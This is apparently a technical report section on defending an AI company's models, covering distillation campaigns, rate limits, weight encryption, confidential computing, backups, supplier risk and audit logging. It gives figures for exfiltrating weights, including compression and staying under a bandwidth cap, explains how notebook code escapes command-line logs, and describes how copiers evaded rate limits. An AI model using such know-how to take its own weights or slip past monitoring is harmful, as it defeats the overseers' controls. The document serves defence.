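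Others have made similar allegations. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, including the three in Anthropic's account. Some details in the advisory look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025.

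It is less clear how much the companies gained. The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A provider has reason to act even if the copies are worse than they appear.

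The campaigns grew after February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of a news report, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, about nine times the February total. The attackers also used stolen credit cards and API keys across the campaigns.

### Rate limits against copying

A rate limit applies to each account, so someone copying a model can get around it by opening more accounts. Collecting E answers through N accounts, each limited to r requests a day, takes at least E/(N × r) days. The table gives this time for 16 million answers.

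| Daily limit per account | 1 account | 500 accounts | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,400 | 3 years | 2.2 days | 67 minutes |
| 1,000 | 44 years | 32 days | 16 hours |
| 100 | 438 years | 320 days | 6.7 days |
| 10 | 4,380 years | 8.8 years | 67 days |

The two highest limits are real limits for free accounts at the provider Groq, where they vary by model, according to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. The February campaigns averaged only 667 exchanges per account (16 million / 24,000) over the whole period, so even a limit of 1,000 a day might never have affected a typical account. Usage varied widely, however. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and a strict limit would have slowed them more.

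Lower limits soon harm honest customers. If the example company has 5,000 customers, each sends an average of 2,000 requests a day. A limit of 100 requests a day would make the service useless to most businesses, and someone copying the model with 24,000 accounts could still finish in a week.

Rate limits are still useful because they force someone copying a model to open many accounts. Each account needs an e-mail address, a means of payment and perhaps a phone number, and the provider may be able to link accounts that share a card or a common pattern. The provider should therefore apply limits to the verified customer or payment method as well as to each key. It can start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they build a payment history. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum, and for subscriptions with unusually high use.

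The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. They acknowledge that copiers have quality checks designed to detect this. A customer suspected by mistake might not have such checks, and would pay for worse answers without knowing it. The example company would do better to ask a suspected customer for identification and suspend the account if the customer doesn't provide it.

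Someone trying to copy a model can buy conversations that other people have already had with it, and no limit at the endpoint helps against this. ClawBeat lists buying user transcripts from resellers among the methods Anthropic reported, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks. The original requests may have come from real customers asking ordinary questions at an ordinary rate.

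## Protecting model weights and training data

Someone who steals a model's weight files gets the model itself and can run it without an account or a rate limit, whereas copying a model through its answers takes millions of requests and yields an imitation. The CIS Controls cover stored data in Control 3, backups in Control 11, and outside companies that hold or process data in Control 15.

### Control 3 for weights, checkpoints, training data and embeddings

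Control 3 has 14 safeguards, six of them in IG1. One requires encryption on laptops and other user devices (3.6), but encryption of data on servers (3.11) and in transit (3.10) starts at IG2. A small company in IG1 must therefore encrypt the laptop to which an engineer copied a small model, but not the shared storage that holds every checkpoint. IG2 also requires companies to document data flows (3.8) and separate data by sensitivity (3.12), and IG3 adds access logging (3.14). A company that trains models should adopt all of these safeguards whatever its group. The example company can use its permission table for the access lists in 3.3, adding a line for embeddings, which only the search service needs to read.

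| Data | What to list | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Every copy, including those on serving nodes | When the company retires the version, except for one archived copy |
| Checkpoints | Run, step and location | Within weeks of the end of the run |
| Training data | Each dataset version, its licence, any personal data in it | By the deadline in the licence or privacy notice |
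| Embeddings | The documents they came from | Together with the document |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that a program can search for texts with a similar meaning. A program trained to reverse this process can often recover much of the original text, so the embedding of a confidential contract needs the same confidentiality label as the contract. In its summary of the Companion Guide, CIS calls for strict retention and deletion rules for model-related data, and for encryption and access controls on embeddings, logs and caches. Someone who deletes a document from a file server may leave its embedding in the search index.

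Checkpoints take up the most space. With Adam, a widely used training method, a full checkpoint often stores 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, four for a more precise copy of it and eight for two running averages. A checkpoint of the example company's 70-billion-parameter model is therefore 980 GB, and 30 checkpoints take up about 29 TB. Safeguard 3.2 requires a yearly review of the data inventory, but a training run can begin and end between two reviews. The training program should therefore add an inventory entry, including a deletion date, every time it saves a checkpoint.

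Under Safeguard 3.12, organisations should not process sensitive data on machines intended for less sensitive data. But an orchestrator normally sends any job to any free node. An organisation can label some nodes for sensitive work and have the orchestrator keep other jobs off them, though this reduces usable capacity. If it reserves eight of its 64 nodes for fine-tuning on customer records and they stand idle half the time, it loses about 6% of the cluster's capacity.

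Access to model weights is easier to log than access to training data. Few programs need to read the weights, so each read is worth logging. A training job reads its dataset continuously, so one log entry per job and dataset is usually enough.

### Encryption at rest and weights in memory

CIS accepts storage-layer encryption as the minimum for Safeguard 3.11. The storage system encrypts data as it writes to the disk and decrypts it when an authorised program reads it. Someone who steals the disk, or a repair firm that receives a failed one, can't read the data. But the storage system still sends readable weights to anyone with a valid credential, even a stolen one.

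CIS mentions client-side encryption as an additional method. A company encrypts the files before storing them and keeps the key elsewhere, so someone with access only to the storage can't read them. The serving node still needs the key, because GPUs can compute only with unencrypted weights. The serving software decrypts the files in main memory as it loads them, and the weights stay readable for as long as the server runs, often weeks. An intruder with full control of the node can therefore copy the weights, or request the key the same way the serving software does.

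| What the thief has | Storage-layer encryption | Client-side encryption | Client-side encryption with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen disk | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| A credential for the storage | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Control of the host machine | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| Control of the serving software | Fails | Fails | Fails |

RAND lists model theft among the threats that encryption at rest and in transit mitigates, but such encryption only protects against theft from storage or the network. An auditor who finds that CIS Safeguard 3.11 (encryption of sensitive data at rest) is satisfied learns very little about the security of the running servers, which are where an attacker from the internet is most likely to arrive.

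Client-side encryption makes disposal easier. If each model version has its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of that version unreadable, including copies the company has forgotten.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a program uses it. The serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to the GPU and its link with the processor, and newer systems also protect the links between GPUs.

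The virtual machine must pass a check called attestation before it receives any weights. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The company's key service verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the version it approved. The service releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks succeed.

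An administrator of the host, or an employee of a cloud provider, can then run the machine without being able to read the model. This holds only if nobody can log in to the virtual machine itself. Attestation establishes only which software started, so an approved container that included a compromised package, such as the malicious LiteLLM release, would pass the check, and the package could read the weights.

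Measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they explain in detail why the results differ.

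Communication causes the delay, while calculation on the GPU barely slows down. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Engineers can remove most of this delay by recording a whole step and replaying it with one command. They can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which accounts for most of the 14% loss when eight GPUs generated short answers and for the 10–13% loss in training.

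Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU rented from Google Cloud. Confidential operation reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% for two models, and the wait for the first word rose by 22% and 28%. The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential figure. Those larger percentages show the extra capacity needed to make up the loss. An earlier study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), measured a loss of 4–8% on the same type of GPU. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause of their higher figures, though untuned software is a plausible one. The example company should measure its own setup and, until it has, plan for the 15–25% spare capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend.

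None of these figures applies to the company's main training run. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a node's network card and its GPUs, and fast training across 64 nodes depends on those transfers. Asad and Grunseid trained on a single node, so their 10–13% figure is probably far too low for the full cluster. Loading weights is also slower. At the two transfer speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 140 GB to one GPU would take 14 or 40 seconds instead of about three, but this matters little for a server that runs for weeks.

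The three studies measured speed and did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. The protection depends on the processor and GPU makers, since someone who extracted a signing key from a chip could forge an attestation. For now, the case for confidential computing is strongest for inference on machines that another company operates.

### How fast the weights can leave

Weights are much larger than the text a model writes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting outbound traffic. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 140 GB of weights are 1,120 gigabits. The last column of the table gives the time if the thief first reduces each weight from 16 bits to four.

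| Outbound speed | 140 GB | 35 GB, after reduction to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 31 hours | 7.8 hours |

The example company's answers need much less bandwidth. At 2 KB each (roughly 330 English words), 10 million answers a day come to 20 GB, an average of 1.85 Mb/s. A cap of 10 Mb/s leaves room for peaks of five times the average. It also makes a theft that would otherwise take 19 minutes last more than a day, which gives staff more time to notice it. Neither the CIS Controls nor RAND's baseline controls for weights include such a cap.

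The calculation assumes that each answer is sent as one compact piece of text. Many services send answers token by token, with each token in its own message. If an answer has 500 tokens and each message takes 250 bytes, the answer grows to 125 KB and average traffic rises to 116 Mb/s. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the weights in under three hours. The company can avoid this by having the serving nodes send compact text to the gateway, which adds the message wrapping outside the capped connection.

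A cap must also apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If each of the 64 nodes had its own 10 Mb/s allowance, a thief who controlled them all could send 640 Mb/s and finish in half an hour. Connections for logs, software updates and copies to a second data centre need limits too. A firewall or switch should enforce the cap, because an intruder with full control of a node could remove a limit set on that node.

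Compressed weights take less time to steal, as the table shows, and the compressed model usually works nearly as well. A thief can also stay far below the cap. At 0.1 Mb/s, which is hard to notice among the model's answers, stealing the full weights takes 130 days and stealing the compressed weights takes 32. The company should therefore compare the total volume of data sent each day with the volume of the answers in the gateway's log.

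A cap on outbound bandwidth works best for protecting large weight files on servers whose only regular output is text. It doesn't help much with small secrets, because someone can send out a million customer records of 1 KB each in 13 minutes at 10 Mb/s. It also can't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

### Backups and the number of copies

Control 11 includes safeguards for automating backups at least weekly (11.2), protecting them as strongly as the original data (11.3) and keeping an isolated copy (11.4). All three belong to IG1. They suit office files, whose owners usually worry more about loss than theft, but each backup of valuable model weights is another copy that an attacker could steal.

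RAND recommends storing model weights in isolation and backing them up regularly, and says one reason for the backups is to help prevent theft. Backups help a company recover from deletion or tampering, but they can't stop anyone from taking the original.

A simple probability model can help in deciding how many copies to keep. Suppose that in a year, each copy is stolen with probability p and lost by the company with probability q, all independently. With n copies, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the probability of losing every copy is qⁿ. Suppose p = 1% and q = 2%, which are invented values. Going from one copy to two cuts the risk of total loss from 2% to 0.04% and raises the risk of theft from 1% to about 2%. The risk of total loss is already negligible with three copies, and with 30 the risk of theft is 26%.

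Backups on the same network can't be assumed to fail independently, because an intruder who encrypts or deletes everything on it destroys all connected copies at once. Safeguard 11.4 calls for an isolated copy for this reason, and one isolated backup therefore gives more protection than several on the same cluster.

A reasonable rule is to back up a checkpoint only if repeating the work would be expensive and no newer backup replaces it. At rental prices of $1,500 to $2,000 an hour for 512 GPUs, a lost day of training costs $36,000 to $48,000 and a lost week about $250,000 to $340,000. The example company could therefore back up its main run every day and keep only the two latest backups, in case one is damaged. Ordinary backup software often keeps daily, weekly and monthly versions, and the company would have to turn that off.

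When the run ends, the company keeps an isolated backup of the released weights, which take up 140 GB without the training state. It keeps the full 980 GB checkpoint only if it plans to continue training. Intermediate checkpoints and experiments that the cluster could repeat in a day need no backup. Researchers who want to keep old checkpoints to study how a model developed should give a reason and an end date.

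The backup needs its own route, since 980 GB would take nine days at 10 Mb/s. That route should lead only to the backup system, and engineers should encrypt the files before they leave the cluster. The company must store the key separately and keep a copy, because the backup is unreadable without the key. Safeguard 11.5, which starts at IG2, calls for a quarterly recovery test. Each test creates another readable copy, so engineers should restore the files on an isolated node, check their hashes and delete them.

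If a company has promised to delete a customer's records after a year, that promise also applies to backups of the training data. If the company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, it can delete every copy of that data by destroying the key.

### Rented GPUs, hosted models and other suppliers

Control 15 has seven safeguards, and IG1 includes only the first, a list of service providers (15.1). IG2 adds a policy (15.2), a classification of providers by risk (15.3) and security requirements in contracts (15.4). IG3 adds assessing providers, monitoring them and ending the relationship securely (15.5 to 15.7). A small company that trains its model on rented GPUs can therefore meet IG1 for this control by listing the GPU provider.

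A provider of rented GPUs controls the host machines and the building. The contract should state who can log in to the hosts, how the provider erases disks and GPU memory before the next customer uses them, and how soon it must report an intrusion. It should also name any subcontractors, because some firms rent out machines that belong to others. The company can verify few of these promises. Attestation lets it check at least part of the setup, and client-side encryption lets it destroy its own key when the contract ends instead of relying on the provider to erase every copy.

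The provider of a hosted model holds the weights, so the customer's concern is the text it sends. The contract should state how long the provider keeps prompts and whether it trains on them. These terms can conflict with abuse detection, for which the provider may want to keep text. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic product that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. CIS also warns that providers may silently update a model and change its behaviour, so customers have reason to ask for fixed versions and advance notice.

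Suppliers with no access to model weights can still expose a company to attack. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

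The 12 hours may understate the effort, because Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the exposed data included some customers' business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*, called such connected applications a common problem but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

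The outcome is consistent with Anthropic keeping its weights apart from its business systems, but it is weak evidence that the separation would stop a determined attacker. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data, so it may not have tried to go further, and neither side has explained how the weights are separated.

The stolen information could also help a later attack. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its online location. The group knew Anthropic's naming formats from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The attackers who breached Mercor had gained access through LiteLLM. Messages and meeting transcripts may contain similar clues.

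The example company can use Safeguards 15.1 and 3.8 together to look for such paths. For each outside application, it records which systems the application can read or change, then checks whether any chain of permissions leads to the weights. A sales program with access to a customer list probably provides no path to them, but a device-management program that can install software on engineers' laptops does, because those engineers can log in to the cluster. The engineers should administer the cluster from separate machines that the program doesn't manage.

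## Audit logs for training, registries and inference

Permissions and encryption limit an intruder's access, but a company needs logs to find out what the intruder reached. CIS covers these in Control 8, Audit Log Management. It warns that attackers know many enterprises keep logs for compliance but rarely analyse them, so an intruder can sometimes control a machine for months or years.

### What Control 8 requires

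Control 8 has 12 safeguards. Three belong to IG1, IG2 adds eight, and IG3 adds one.

| Safeguard | Group | What CIS asks for | On a cluster or at an endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | IG1 | A documented process for collecting, reviewing and keeping logs | It should name the orchestrator, storage, registry and gateway as sources |
| 8.2 | IG1 | Logging enabled on all assets | Some of these sources record little until someone configures them |
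| 8.3 | IG1 | Enough storage for the logs | The gateway writes far more than everything else |
| 8.4 | IG2 | At least two synchronised time sources | Needed to match a file access to a short job |
| 8.5 | IG2 | Detailed logs on assets with sensitive data | Job and model identifiers are missing from the list of fields |
| 8.6, 8.7 | IG2 | Logs of DNS queries and requested web addresses | Training nodes contact few outside hosts, so a new one stands out |
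| 8.8 | IG2 | Command-line logs | Code in notebooks escapes them |
| 8.9 | IG2 | Central collection | Entries must leave the node before the container disappears |
| 8.10 | IG2 | Retention for at least 90 days | Too short for training records |
| 8.11 | IG2 | Review at least weekly | Software has to do most of the reading |
| 8.12 | IG3 | Service provider logs, where supported | The main record for a cluster of rented GPUs |

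A company in IG1 must collect logs, but Control 8 sets no retention period for that group. Safeguard 3.14, which requires logging access to sensitive data, applies only at IG3, so an IG1 company can meet every safeguard in its group without recording who read its model weights.

CIS distinguishes system logs, which record when processes start, stop or crash, from audit logs, which record what users did. On a training cluster, a company should protect and keep the scheduler's list of job starts and ends as an audit log. The list looks like a system log by CIS's definition, but it is often the only record of who ran which job.

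Clock synchronisation (8.4) matters more on a cluster than in an office. Suppose one job on a node ends at 14:02, another starts at 14:03, and the storage log records only the node's address and a time. If the storage system's clock is two minutes slow, investigators will blame the first job for files that the second one read. The gateway handles 116 requests per second, so a two-second error there covers 232 requests, and every log entry needs a request ID that the serving software also records.

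DNS is the service that turns names into network addresses. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, in which malware sent credentials to an outside server, DNS logs can show which machines looked up that server's name. Containers in Kubernetes usually send their queries to the cluster's own DNS service, which forwards them, so a log kept outside the cluster may show only the cluster as their source. The company should log queries inside the cluster, where it can still tell the containers apart.

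Central collection (8.9) has to be continuous, because Kubernetes removes a container's local log files soon after it deletes the container. The central store should be append-only, and the cluster's administrators shouldn't administer it. An intruder with full control of a node can then stop its log collector or send false entries, but can't erase what has already arrived. CIS recommends periodically comparing the logs with the asset inventory to find machines that have stopped sending logs. On a cluster, software can do this every few minutes, using the orchestrator's list of running jobs.

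The example company's gateway writes 70 million log entries a week, and reading them all at one per second would take more than two years. A weekly review (8.11) can therefore cover only summaries, such as old keys used from new addresses, refused requests, and the accounts whose usage has changed the most. Because a thief can copy the company's weights in 19 minutes, some events should raise an alert immediately, such as when an unexpected account reads production weights or someone approves their own request.

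Safeguard 8.12 gives three examples of provider logs: logins and permission checks, the creation and disposal of data, and changes to user accounts. File reads aren't among them, so a company that rents its whole cluster could collect all three and still have no record of who downloaded the model.

### Records from the cluster and the registry

| Source | What it records | What it usually leaves out |
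|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator audit log | Who created, changed or deleted a job, or opened a shell in a container | What the person typed in that shell |
| Scheduler record | The job's user, nodes, start, end and outcome | The code it ran and the files it read |
| Object-storage access log | Which credential read, wrote or deleted which file | The person behind the credential |
| Registry events | Who added, approved or withdrew a version | Changes made directly to the files in storage |
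| Serving software's load log | Which files a server loaded, and when | Where the files came from |

Default settings often leave gaps in audit logs. In a self-managed Kubernetes cluster, the API server writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy defining which events to record. Cloud storage services commonly log the creation of a storage area by default, but not reads of the files in it. Slurm can store a job's submission script with its accounting record if an administrator turns this on.

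Safeguard 3.14 requires companies to log disposals. If an inventory lists 30 checkpoints and the storage holds 29, the company needs a deletion record to determine whether its clean-up program removed the missing one.

A storage log can be hard to read because programs fetch large files in pieces. At 8 MB per piece, loading a 140 GB model takes 17,500 requests, each with its own log entry. Software should combine these entries into one event that gives the account, model version, total volume and time. The software can then compare that event with the permission table.

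### Tracing a suspect model to its source

Suppose that on 14 September an engineer notices that the example company's abuse filter, which the company fine-tuned on its own examples, approves any request containing a certain odd phrase. The fault could come from the released files, the training code or the data. Investigators start with the deployed model and work backwards.

| Record | What it reveals | If it is missing |
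|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Version 2.3 of the filter approved the requests | Two versions may have been in service that day |
| Load log | The server loaded files whose hashes match the signed manifest | Nobody can tell a faulty release from files that someone replaced later |
| Registry events | Job 48213 added version 2.3 on 2 June, and a release engineer approved it on 4 June | Every fine-tuning job from that period is a candidate |
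| Scheduler record | The job's submitter, container image, code revision and dataset | The investigators have a job number and nothing behind it |
| Storage log, reads | The job read version 12 of the dataset | They know only which dataset the job was supposed to read |
| Storage log, writes | A notebook's credential added 400 examples on 28 May | They can find the new examples but not their origin |
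| Login records | The notebook belonged to an employee who had logged in that morning | They can't connect the notebook to a login |

Investigators compare the hash in the load log with the hash of the signed release. If the hashes match, the fault arose before the company signed the release, so the investigators look at training. If the hashes differ, they look for whoever wrote to the serving storage after the signing.

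2 June and 14 September are 104 days apart. A company that deletes every log after 90 days would have lost all the events from the registry onwards, and the trail would end at a version number. Safeguard 8.10 sets a minimum of 90 days, which suits an intrusion noticed within weeks. A model can stay in service for a year or more, so the company should keep its training records for as long as any version descended from it is in use, and perhaps a year longer. These records are small. If each of the 300 daily jobs leaves 10 KB, including its script and settings, a year of them takes up about 1.1 GB.

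A code revision identifies the code that ran only if the researcher committed all changes before submitting the job. Researchers often don't, so the submission tool should either reject a job with uncommitted changes or store a copy of them.

Each record must also contain the identifier that leads to the next one. If the registry entry gives only the time at which the new version arrived, investigators have to guess which job produced it. One incomplete record is enough to break the trail. If each of the seven has a 95% chance of being complete, independently of the others, the whole trail is complete about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The company can test the trail by choosing a deployed model every quarter and tracing it back through the records. This would expose gaps that reviewing individual logs would miss, though Control 8 doesn't require it.

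Even a complete chain of log records identifies only an account. Someone may have stolen the employee's session, and the 400 examples may be harmless. Investigators would still have to search the examples for the phrase, or retrain the filter without them and see whether the fault disappears. On a Ray cluster where everyone shares one token, the records might not even identify an account.

### Why notebooks escape command-line logging

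For safeguard 8.8, CIS suggests collecting logs from PowerShell, Bash and remote administrative terminals. PowerShell and Bash are shells, programs that read typed commands and start other programs to carry them out. Shell logs show much of what an administrator or intruder did on an office server.

In a notebook, the browser sends the code in each cell to the kernel, a Python process that may run for days. The kernel executes the code without a shell, so the command-line log doesn't record it. A researcher, or a thief using the researcher's session, can list a folder of checkpoints, open one and send it to an outside address with a few lines of Python, and the log would contain only the command that started the notebook server, perhaps from the previous week.

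When a notebook cell runs a system command, the notebook starts a shell for that one command. Bash doesn't normally write the command to its history file, but an operating system log of new processes does include it. For an ordinary script, the process log shows that someone ran "python train.py" but not what the file contained at the time.

A saved notebook is poor evidence of what code ran, because its owner can edit or delete a cell after running it, or run cells out of order. The usual Python kernel also keeps a history of the cells it has run, but stores it in the user's own folder.

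A company can have the notebook server copy each piece of code to the central log before passing it to the kernel. This records most activity, but the copies will include any credentials that researchers paste into cells, and they may not show what a notebook does if its code downloads and runs further code. Recording what the notebook does to other systems is more reliable. If each notebook has its own short-lived storage credential, tied to one researcher, the storage log shows every file the notebook reads or writes there, whatever code it runs. DNS queries and network flow logs can help show where the data went.

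### What to record for each request

Safeguard 8.5 lists the event source, date, username, timestamp, source and destination addresses, and "other useful elements that could assist in a forensic investigation". Most of what an investigator needs from an inference endpoint's logs falls under that last phrase, so a company could omit all of it and still pass an audit.

Even the listed source and destination addresses are of limited use without other logs. On a serving node, the source address of every request is the gateway's, so only the gateway can record the customer's address. The destination is whichever copy of the model was free, so that address is useful only if the load log shows which version the copy was running.

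OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records that programs produce about their own activity, and it has conventions for generative AI. It calls the record of one operation, such as a call to a model, a span. The table compares safeguard 8.5 with the project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and with the longer list of fields in its *Gen AI*.

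| What an investigator needs | Nearest item in 8.5 | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | None | The model requested and the model that answered |
| System-prompt version | None | The prompt's name, or the full instructions if someone opts in |
| Key | Username | None specific to generative AI |
| Token counts | None | Input and output tokens, with separate counts for cached and reasoning tokens |
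| Tool calls | None | The tool's name and a call ID, with arguments and results if someone opts in |
| Filter decisions | None | None, though the fields for evaluation results could hold one |

The system prompt contains the instructions an operator puts before the user's text. Changing it can change a model's behaviour as much as a new version of the weights can, so an investigator needs to know which prompt was in force. The gateway can log a 32-byte hash of the prompt while the company stores the text once. The gateway should identify the key by a short ID and never log the key itself. The log should also include the filter's decision and version, because nobody could have begun the investigation of the abuse filter without knowing the version.

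Token counts can reveal a thief who sends a few very long requests. Together with keys, addresses and times, they can also point to distillation. Logging tool calls matters most when the model acts for a user. If a model deletes a file, an investigator needs to know which tool it called and with what arguments, but OpenTelemetry leaves out the arguments, among other fields, unless someone opts in.

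The conventions are useful but unsettled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Some field names have already changed. For example, OpenTelemetry replaced the field for prompt tokens with one for input tokens, but it tells existing tools to keep producing the old fields until the user opts into the new ones. An alert that adds up only the new field would therefore miss tokens from any program that still writes the old one. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, but warns that a gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Programs therefore have to log the tools they run locally.

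Following OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI doesn't guarantee a useful audit log. For a call to a model, the only fields they always require are the kind of operation and the provider. They recommend token counts but don't require them. Engineers also often keep just a sample of spans, which is enough to measure average speed but leaves some requests unrecorded. A company should record every request in its audit log and sample only the performance data.

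### How much a content log adds

The example company's 10 million requests produce 3 GB of metadata a day at 300 bytes per request. A content log needs about 4 KB per request if the average prompt and answer are 2 KB each.

| | Metadata | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | 300 bytes | 4 KB |
| Per day | 3 GB | 40 GB |
| Over 90 days | 270 GB | 3.6 TB |

The content log is about 13 times larger, but at 3.6 TB it still fits on one ordinary hard drive. Searching that much text fast costs more than storing it, but the expense is minor for a company that runs 512 GPUs.

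The figure could be much too low if customers hold long conversations. Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, and the OpenTelemetry field for input holds the full chat history. If each exchange adds 4 KB, the twentieth request contains 80 KB, and the log of all 20 requests takes up 840 KB, of which only 80 KB is distinct text. Storing each message once, under the conversation's ID, avoids the repetition.

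Metadata is enough to detect many kinds of misuse. It can show that a key is suddenly being used from a new country, that an account's spending has multiplied, or that hundreds of accounts follow the same daily pattern. However, it can't show which confidential document a model revealed, whether a hidden instruction in a web page caused a tool call, or what a banned customer was trying to do. RAND recommends regularly monitoring and auditing interactions with a model's interface, but doesn't specify whether that includes the text of prompts and responses.

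The argument against keeping the text is that, as CIS notes, prompts, answers and logs often contain sensitive information even when users never intended to provide any. Safeguard 3.4, in IG1, requires both a minimum and a maximum retention period for data, while 8.10 sets only a minimum for audit logs. If a company treats its content log as an audit log, 8.10 appears to require it to keep every customer's prompts for at least 90 days.

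A company can keep metadata as the audit log for 90 days or more, and classify message text as sensitive data with a much shorter limit. The safeguards can be read to allow this, because 8.5 doesn't name message content among its fields and 8.2 lets the company define what it logs in its own process. The documentation should state this choice, because an auditor may otherwise assume that one retention period covers both.

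### DeepSeek's exposed log database

In January 2025, Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found an exposed database running on ClickHouse, a program many companies use to store and search logs. Anyone on the internet could query the database without a password. One table held more than a million entries, with chat history, API keys and details of internal systems in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

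The entries dated from 6 January, and Wiz published its findings on the 29th, according to Fortune (2025), so the table covered about three weeks at most. A million entries is small for a popular chatbot, and the example company's gateway would write as many in 2.4 hours, so the table probably held only part of DeepSeek's traffic. Wiz queried the database only to list what was there, and did not report whether anyone else had found it first.

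DeepSeek had collected logs and put them in one place, as safeguards 8.2 and 8.9 recommend, but the database holding them didn't require a login. This gave outsiders full control over the database, so an intruder could presumably have altered or deleted the entries as well as read them.

The table had a column of span names that referred to internal programming interfaces, which suggests that it held data for monitoring performance and finding faults. Engineers use such data every day and tend to give many colleagues access to it, so it is a bad place for customers' conversations. OpenTelemetry recommends that tools leave out prompts and answers by default. But its conventions also let a company add a program that uploads the text to separate storage, and they recommend running it for every request, even those whose spans the company doesn't keep. Engineers who keep 1% of spans may therefore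 not realize that they are keeping all of the text.

### Provider retention and the order on OpenAI's logs

Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider's retention terms. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, reports that OpenAI had a policy of keeping temporary chats and API responses for 30 days. Anthropic has a stricter enterprise product with zero data retention. Terms can differ between a provider's chatbot and its API, so customers should check the terms for the exact product they use, including any longer retention period for text that an abuse filter has flagged.

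A court can override these terms. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered API data and chats that users had deleted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. The court reasoned that even transient data can be critical evidence once a lawsuit has begun, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. A few days later, the court declined to reconsider the order.

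On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the two sides that freed OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* mentions exceptions, including logs the company had already saved. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) adds that the *Times* still wanted it to keep certain user data from April to September 2025. The April date fits the 30-day policy, since text due for deletion on 13 May would have been written in mid-April.

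The order was in force for 136 days. During that time, a business that had relied on OpenAI's policy to promise its own users deletion within 30 days may have been unable to keep that promise. At the example company, the same order would have increased the stored text from 30 days' worth (1.2 TB) to 166 days' worth (6.6 TB).

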